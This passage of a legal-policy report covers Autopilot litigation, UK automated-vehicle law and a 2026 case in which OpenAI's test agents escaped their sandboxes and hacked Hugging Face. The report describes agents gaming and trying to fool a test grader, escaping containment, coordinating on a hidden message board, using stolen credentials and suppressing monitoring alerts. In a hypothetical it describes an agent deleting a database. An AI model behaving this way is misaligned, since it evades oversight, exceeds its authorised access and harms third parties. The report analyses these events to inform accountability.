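Other courts have treated the same product differently. Two California juries found for Tesla in 2023. *Tesla v. Banner* (2025) also arose from a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in the spring of 2019. In that case, a state appeals court refused to let the driver's family seek punitive damages, reasoning that Autopilot met every industry standard and that Tesla had warned against misuse. Five months later, a federal jury in the same state awarded $200 million in punitive damages. The evidence about Tesla's conduct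 was not identical in the two cases, but it's hard to see how a manufacturer could have predicted both outcomes.

### The recall beside the verdict

NHTSA was looking at Autopilot while the lawsuit crept forward:

| Date | Lawsuit | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Crash in Key Largo | |
| April 2021 | Benavides's family sues | |
| August 2021 | | Opens an investigation into Autopilot |
| December 2023 | | Tesla recalls about two million cars |
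| April 2024 | | Closes the investigation and opens another, into whether the recall worked |
| August 2025 | Jury finds Tesla 33 per cent at fault | |
| February 2026 | Judge upholds the verdict | |

The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that its name led them to trust it too much. Tesla's remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored them. The update reached nearly every Tesla in the country, 28 months after the investigation began. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought it would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended that day.

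But Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and NHTSA counted 20 crashes after the recall. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended this restriction and better monitoring of drivers to six carmakers, but Tesla did not reply. The plaintiffs in Miami argued that the car was defective because it lacked both. So the jury punished Tesla partly for an omission that the NTSB had criticised years before and NHTSA had not made Tesla fix.

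The jury could award only money, so its verdict did not change the cars, and the recall did not compensate victims. Discovery gave the plaintiffs facts they would not otherwise have had, but only after a struggle. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025, because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

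It took a licensing agency to stop Tesla using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The state's DMV, which licenses carmakers to sell there, accused Tesla of misleading advertising in 2022. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding against the company and threatened to suspend its sales licence for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the name, and the DMV dropped the threat in February 2026.

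### The appeal

According to Insurance Journal (2026), Judge Bloom ruled that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief for Tesla in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

How much Tesla owes depends largely on how Florida's cap on punitive damages is calculated. The state generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom multiplied the full $129 million, which gives a ceiling of $387 million. Tesla's supporters multiply only its $42.57 million share, which gives a ceiling of $127.7 million and would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. If the court threw out the punitive damages entirely, Tesla would owe $42.57 million, less than the settlement it refused.

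Four business groups attack the verdict itself in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the jury judged a 2019 car by later standards, that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash, and that a company could avoid such verdicts by leaving out driver assistance. They want design choices left to "engineers and safety regulators". The worry about hindsight is reasonable, and the crash would have been hard for any safety system to prevent because McGee's foot was on the accelerator. But General Motors had been selling a driver-assistance system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. And no regulator had set a standard for such systems in 2019, so deferring to regulators would have left the design choices to Tesla.

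The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the verdict or cut the punitive damages. Electrek reported that about three weeks earlier, the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a political committee tied to one of Tesla's lobbying firms. The firm has many clients, and there is no evidence that the gift concerned Tesla. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in the Florida senate in March 2026, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

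Tesla has kept most cases away from juries. In September 2026 it settled another case shortly before trial (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026)). The next month an appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class over Tesla's claims about self-driving (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)).

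### Britain decides in advance who answers

Britain's Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, before any company ran a driverless taxi service in the country. The Act followed a review by the government's law reform bodies, which concluded that extending the rules written for human drivers would not be enough.

Ministers must first authorise a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles they apply must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or the software company, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Ministers can fine the company, order it to fix problems, or suspend the authorisation.

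If the vehicle needs someone who can take over, that person is called the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, but remains responsible for things like insurance and must take control when the car issues a valid request. If the vehicle doesn't need such a person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Victims claim under an earlier Act, from 2018, which makes the vehicle's insurer pay first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore only has to show that the self-driving car caused the accident, not what was wrong with its software.

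The Act would have affected the three American cases differently. Cruise's managers would have faced greater legal risk, because hiding safety information from the British authorities is a crime with a sentence of up to two years, or 14 if the hidden danger kills or seriously injures somebody. McGee would have gained nothing, because Autopilot is not self-driving and its user is the driver. Tesla would have had to market its cars more carefully, since the Act makes it an offence to market a car that is not self-driving in a way that confuses people about whether it is. Vasquez would have had no immunity either, because her test car would not have had an authorisation.

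Most of this has not yet taken effect. The government brought forward permits for pilot taxi and bus services to spring 2026 and plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Until then there is no British record to compare with the American one.

### What changed in 2026

In June the US Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. But in July the administration was also working on safety requirements for how such cars behave on the road, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported. NHTSA will first ask the public how to measure safe driving. Its tests must be objective and repeatable, a requirement the airbag rule failed to meet in 1972. A binding standard is probably years away.

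In the meantime, the agency has relied on pressure. On 8 July its head told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

Some states went further. Since May, Texas has required companies to get authorisation from its motor vehicle department to run driverless vehicles commercially, and the department can withdraw it. Since 1 July, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, an officer who stopped a driverless car had nobody to ticket. In New York, the governor proposed in January to allow robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February for lack of support in the legislature.

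## The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Uber, Cruise and Tesla chose to put their software on public roads, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, never meant the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to leave its test machines. It was measuring their hacking ability in an environment it had tried to close off from the internet. The agents got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended.

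### Two months of warnings

OpenAI runs its test agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Some tasks need extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch it from an internal package service, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, which the company published on the same day in August, describe how the trouble began there in May:

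| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent, stuck on a task it could not finish offline, tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed | |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another in the service, which became a message board | |
| By 26 May | Agents reached the internet | One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
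| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the service | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked the service out | Security staff found the intrusion, took the service offline and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board | |

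The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that agents had been communicating with one another, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Similarly, at the FAA, flight-test staff had seen the stronger version of the 737 MAX's software, but the engineers judging its safety had not.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI's own dates support Bonta's claim. By 5 July its staff knew that agents had taken over an internal system during a hacking test, and two days later they resumed the tests. Staff could not have known that the agents would find another unknown flaw in the repaired service, or which outside company they would reach, but they could reasonably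 have expected another attempt to get out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI had also removed the safeguards it puts on its public products, to measure the most the models could do. After the incident, it found that the standard ChatGPT setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. It also ran its automatic review system on some of the agents' records, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. Measuring a model's full hacking ability may well require switching off its refusals, but it is less clear why it required running without a monitor on the agent's actions.

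### How a test became an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a software flaw to turn into a working attack. As proof, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up on them, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the incident came from this group.

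METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Within hours of starting the new message board, agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the grader would check how they had obtained each flag and disqualify cheats. They therefore looked for ways to fool the grader, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked.

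OpenAI (2026) first announced that the agents were after the test's solutions. Both versions describe cheating, and neither involves a wish to hurt Hugging Face. OpenAI's grader did not make the check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. Some agents recorded doubts. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then noted that the goal was a solution. Such passages could matter in court because hacking laws usually depend on what someone knew or intended.

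On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. From 11 to 13 July agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's production systems and some internal data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

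An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's main models, also took part. One of these copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also used accounts on four other online services. One agent broke into a customer's application hosted on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

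### Seven hundred agents or twelve hundred

Some accounts of the incident put the number of agents at about 700 and others at about 1,200 because they count different things. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Bonta's complaint includes both numbers, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Both are estimates because METR's data missed a small fraction of the activity.

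METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. OpenAI set the dates the team could examine and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR wrote that, apart from cases it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of its editing. The NTSB also relies on companies' help, but it can investigate a crash without an airline's permission.

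The team did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had investigated the attack. A court would want to know why staff missed the warnings in May and June, and so far the only public account of that is OpenAI's own. The company says it is still reviewing the matter.

### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the material. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

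On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI to agents misusing its internal systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

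Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own alert came first. The accounts differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI's alert was about agents attacking OpenAI, and Hugging Face's evidence helped to show that the same agents had attacked Hugging Face. On either account, nobody at OpenAI noticed during the attack that its agents were inside another company's systems.

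### Other intrusions

On 28 July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious, only "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. More cases have since become known. Bonta's complaint covers earlier ones at RubyGems, which distributes Ruby software, the German site DseWiki, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents also took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state alleges that some of those agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

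Other AI companies have this problem too. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that AI firms had disclosed multiple cases in which their most advanced models hacked outside companies and government websites. By late September there were reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of bad behaviour by agents (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). These could range from blocked attempts to real break-ins, so the total is a poor measure of harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026).

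### Letters and subpoenas from the states

State attorneys general were the first public officials to act. In early August, fifteen of them, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told the company to keep every record of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A preservation letter puts a company on notice, which makes it easier for a court to punish the company if it later destroys evidence. The letter does not accuse anyone of breaking the law or demand any documents.

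The states still had some facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. This matters because product rules often apply only once a company sells or releases something.

Alabama followed on 24 August with a subpoena, which legally requires a reply, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). By 6 September California had opened an investigation too. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some leverage over the company. In 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in return for a binding agreement on security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general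 Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement's commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, but OpenAI's agents still got out the following year.

Bonta served his own subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that OpenAI sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling.

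### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

The day before Bonta served that subpoena, a public-interest law group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. LASST was not a victim of the hack, but says it was harmed because it had to divert work and resources to deal with the incident.

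LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also alleges that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this either knowingly or "in willful blindness". The second allegation is harder to prove, because nothing in OpenAI's or METR's accounts suggests that anyone at the company knew about the attack while it was happening. LASST will probably have to rely on what staff saw in May and June and what they chose not to follow up. A recent California law bars OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents acted on their own.

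LASST is asking for an injunction, not damages. It would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing others to, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. Much of that is already illegal, but an injunction would let a judge punish a breach as contempt of court. Tyler Whitmer, the group's founder, told Axios he hopes it would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. The injunction would bind only OpenAI, so other companies would change only if they expected to be sued.

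Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in LASST's case or in California's. When OpenAI announced its involvement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was grateful for the collaboration. OpenAI gave the company special access to its models for defensive work, and the two investigated the attack together. Hugging Face may also have little to gain from suing. Its known losses are mostly staff time, rebuilt machines and some exposed data, and damages for those would be tiny compared with the harm a similar attack could do to a hospital or a bank. A state can try to fill that gap by suing over a danger to the public.

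### California's complaint

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, on 16 November, also in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. He also claims public nuisance, arguing that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

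The most striking evidence is Bonta's statement that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had disclosed only 27 cases to the public. His press release puts the total at "at least 80". Some of the gap between 80 and 27 may have an innocent explanation, since "loss of control" has no fixed meaning and OpenAI was still going through its records. But the state learned the higher number before discovery in the lawsuit began, through an investigation that had been open for about ten weeks when Bonta sued.

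He also cites what OpenAI has published since the attack. In early October it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Publishing such findings helps others understand the danger, but it also gives plaintiffs material to use in court. If the suit succeeds largely on OpenAI's own reports, other developers may publish less.

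The claim that OpenAI misled people looks stronger than the nuisance claim. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. By OpenAI's own account, agents had administrator access to an internal system from 26 June until the company cut them off on 5 July. The nuisance claim is harder to make because the known damage fell on particular organisations and the wider harm has not happened. Bonta has to persuade a judge that the risk itself interferes with something the public shares.

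California wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the practices, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But courts can count in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

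An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI took the problem seriously and had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. Other companies' problems have no bearing on the allegation that OpenAI misled people, which depends on whether its own assurances were true. But Pusateri's objection is a fair criticism of using lawsuits to govern an industry, because even a complete victory for California would leave the other developers free to test their agents as they do now.

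At least eight states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and gave dangerous advice. On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a court to temporarily bar the company from developing its technology further.

### A pledge and a hearing in Washington

On 29 September, the day LASST sued, President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, met privately with AI executives. The White House said the executives signed a safety pledge, which Trump described as "morally binding". Under the pledge, every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and should put in place "layers of controls and audits".

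A company faces no fine or court case for breaking a moral commitment. NHTSA similarly relied on voluntary safety plans after the Uber death in Tempe. The new document may still have some legal use, because if a company publicly promises audits and doesn't carry them out, a state attorney general could argue that it deceived the public, much as Bonta argues about OpenAI's earlier assurances.

The next day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said agents are like any other product and those who make them recklessly should answer for the damage. He planned a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to companies and users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Altman declined to attend, and an OpenAI spokesperson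 said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, and Andy Kim of New Jersey said the country could not depend on companies' voluntary commitments. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut promoted another of Hawley's bills, which he co-sponsors. It would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents such as loss of control.

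The witnesses also split between the two routes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, wanted Congress to require outside evaluators inside AI companies while they develop and use their models. He also wanted companies to preserve the agents' written reasoning. METR's work had depended on both, and OpenAI had provided both voluntarily.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argued that existing law could already do a good deal, pointing to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission's power resembles the law California is using but applies nationwide. Ohm thought criminal law would be less useful where prosecutors have to prove intent, because legislators wrote that standard for human beings. He still wanted Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

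### What each institution had achieved, and how fast

OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on 21 July. Counting from that day, the institutions acted in this order:

| Days | Step | What it could force OpenAI to do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Fifteen attorneys general have sent their preservation letter | Nothing directly, though it makes destroying evidence riskier |
| 34 | Alabama announces a subpoena | Answer the state's questions |
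| 36 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Nothing, since both were voluntary |
| 70 | LASST sues | Obey an injunction, if the group wins |
| 70 | The White House announces the companies' commitment | Nothing |
| 71 | The Senate subcommittee holds its hearing | Nothing unless Congress passes a law |
| 71 | California serves its subpoena | Hand over documents |
| 118 | California sues | Obey an injunction, pay penalties and give up profits, if the state wins |

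The states were fast by the standards of earlier technologies. Mississippi sued the cigarette companies thirty years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, while Bonta took less than four months. The state investigators also revealed the difference between 80 incidents and 27, which neither OpenAI's nor METR's public reports had shown.

But a quick lawsuit does not by itself change what a company does. No ruling in California's case had been reported by early December, when the suit was less than three weeks old, and a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles could stop Cruise within 22 days because Cruise needed the department's permit to operate. When OpenAI's agents escaped, no American agency issued permits for testing AI models inside a company, so there was no permit to suspend and Bonta had to go to court.

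OpenAI itself made the quickest changes. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all work on the model that had led the attack. It has since promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI can drop these measures at any time unless the 2025 agreement with California requires them.

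## Suing over harm done by an AI agent

Neither suit over the Hugging Face attack seeks damages for Hugging Face itself. Other victims of AI agents will want compensation, and the Trump administration is relying on the threat of their lawsuits to keep developers careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But courts have set few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm or how careful its developer has to be.

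In a hypothetical case, a food wholesaler pays a small IT contractor to maintain its ordering system. The contractor rents an AI agent from a large developer, and a technician tells the agent to fix a login fault. The agent deletes the database and builds an empty one in its place, which fixes the fault. The backups were in the same account, so they are lost too. The wholesaler loses $3 million, and the contractor goes bankrupt.

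### Whom to sue

The wholesaler can't sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. It can sue the developer, the contractor or the technician, though the technician is unlikely to have $3 million. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* points out that the cloud company hosting the model may be another target. If the contractor had built its agent on a model that anyone can download, deciding who should pay would be even harder.

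In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. That was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. It argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind American courts, but its reasoning would apply to most AI customer-service agents.

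Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to handle applications, and none hired him. He sued Workday for discrimination rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the main claims proceed. She reasoned that the employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which could make it their agent in the older legal sense of someone who acts for another. In May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide case. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Federal discrimination statutes mention agents expressly, so the reasoning may not help the wholesaler, but the case shows that a supplier can't always leave the blame to its customers.

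Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would treat an AI agent much as courts treat an employee. An employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, but generally not for those committed on a private errand. Lior thinks whoever controls an AI agent should answer for everything it does, because software doesn't run private errands. The party in control would often be the developer while a type of agent is new, and the business that runs it once such agents are common. If both had control, the victim could collect full damages from either.

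*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives an example of an agent straying from its task. A man asked it to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would have courts read the log of instructions and actions to find where the agent left the task its user had authorised. If it left on its own, the rules on defective products could apply. This would suit the wholesaler, because an instruction to fix a login fault doesn't authorise anyone to delete the database. The approach works only if somebody kept the log, so Yao would make proper logging part of a developer's duty of care.

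### A duty to strangers

The wholesaler has never dealt with the developer. Since *MacPherson*, the 1916 Buick case, makers have owed reasonable care to strangers whom their products might physically injure. But negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. If a developer's carelessness led its sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer would have no negligence claim against the developer.

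The wholesaler's claim may therefore depend on whether deleting a database counts as damage to property. American courts have not agreed on this. If it does count, the developer owed a duty of care. If the loss is purely financial, a judge could dismiss the claim before a jury heard it. The wholesaler also has a contract with the contractor, but the contractor has no money.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, wants judges to widen the duty so that developers must take care not to release agents that do things the law would treat as intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Destroying a company's records without permission would probably qualify. He prefers this to treating agents as employees, which he thinks raises serious conceptual problems. For instance, courts decide whether an employee was careless by asking what a reasonable person would have done, and they have no settled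 equivalent for software.

### Carelessness or a defect

Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers today. The wholesaler would therefore have to show that the developer took less than reasonable care. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that existing rules can handle these harms with some adjustment. Courts already ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Making an agent ask before it deletes anything costs very little, so a developer that left this out would probably be found negligent. If the developer had included it and the contractor had switched it off, the contractor would be to blame. Herbosch would hold users responsible when they understood the risk, and place more responsibility on developers when the system is too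 complex for users to understand.

Proof is harder when the missing precaution is less obvious. No programmer wrote an instruction to delete the database; the behaviour came from training. The evidence of what the developer knew is in the developer's own files. The wholesaler would need discovery and expert witnesses, and because of the expense it might settle for little or not sue.

Courts have let plaintiffs win without showing exactly what the defendant did wrong. In 1944 California's highest court upheld a verdict for a waitress injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, because bottles don't normally explode and jurors could infer that the bottler had been careless. Lior told Axios that a court could similarly infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's software. Ramakrishnan would let any plaintiff go to a jury after proving that an AI model had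 clearly malfunctioned.

Product liability could spare the wholesaler some of this work, if software is a product. The best-known ruling on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app, and she sued in federal court in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the point. Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

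Even a favourable ruling might not bring strict liability. The strictest rule covers manufacturing defects, such as a crack in a single bottle. An AI model's errors usually come from how the developer trained it, which courts tend to treat as design, where the test is close to negligence. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes classing inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable however careful it had been.

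Product liability generally applies only once somebody sells or distributes the product, so it would probably not cover agents that escape from a company's internal tests, as OpenAI's did. This gap is Ramakrishnan's best argument for relying mainly on negligence, because the duty to take reasonable care can cover a model that its developer is still testing or has given away, or that thieves have stolen.

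### Causation, and the defence California abolished

The wholesaler must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused its loss, which usually means showing that proper care would more likely than not have prevented it. If better testing would have caught the behaviour 40 per cent of the time, the wholesaler gets nothing, whereas at 60 per cent it would get the full $3 million. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule that some courts use when a doctor's mistake may have deprived a patient of a chance of recovery. The defendant pays for the lost chance, which here would be 40 per cent of $3 million, or $1.2 million.

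The harm must also have been foreseeable. Lior argues that the developer only had to foresee the general kind of harm, even if nobody there could have predicted that this agent would delete this database. AI companies know that their systems sometimes pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted, and they sell them anyway. This is a good argument, and every published incident strengthens it. Yao accepts that it helps to establish a duty of care but notes that it doesn't settle how a court should divide the fault.

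Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that someone else was at fault. A developer may therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did. This can sound very similar to the barred defence, so judges will have to distinguish the two.

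### Dividing the $3 million

Suppose the wholesaler gets past these obstacles, and the jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the developer and 40 per cent on the bankrupt contractor. Some states use several liability, in which each defendant pays only its own share. There, the developer pays $1.8 million and the wholesaler bears the other $1.2 million. Other states use joint and several liability, in which the victim can collect everything from any defendant at fault. The developer then pays $3 million and can try to recover $1.2 million from the contractor's bankruptcy, where it will probably get very little.

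Many states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, which in Pennsylvania is generally 60 per cent. If a jury there assigned the developer 60 per cent of the fault, the developer would be liable for the full $3 million. At 59 per cent, it would owe $1.77 million.

The wholesaler may also be partly to blame for letting the contractor keep the backups in the same account as the database. Most states would reduce its award by its share of the fault. Many of those states award nothing if that share reaches 50 or 51 per cent, and in a few states any fault can defeat the claim.

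### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people divide fault in such cases. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors, and each read two of four short invented cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted a business's data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the participants learned some of the rules for converting fault into damages and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

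About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI at least once. They did so in 97 of the 389 answers that passed a reading check, most often in the cases about lost data and a leaked manuscript. When they could no longer blame the AI, they gave at least some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user in 71 of those 97 answers (73 per cent).

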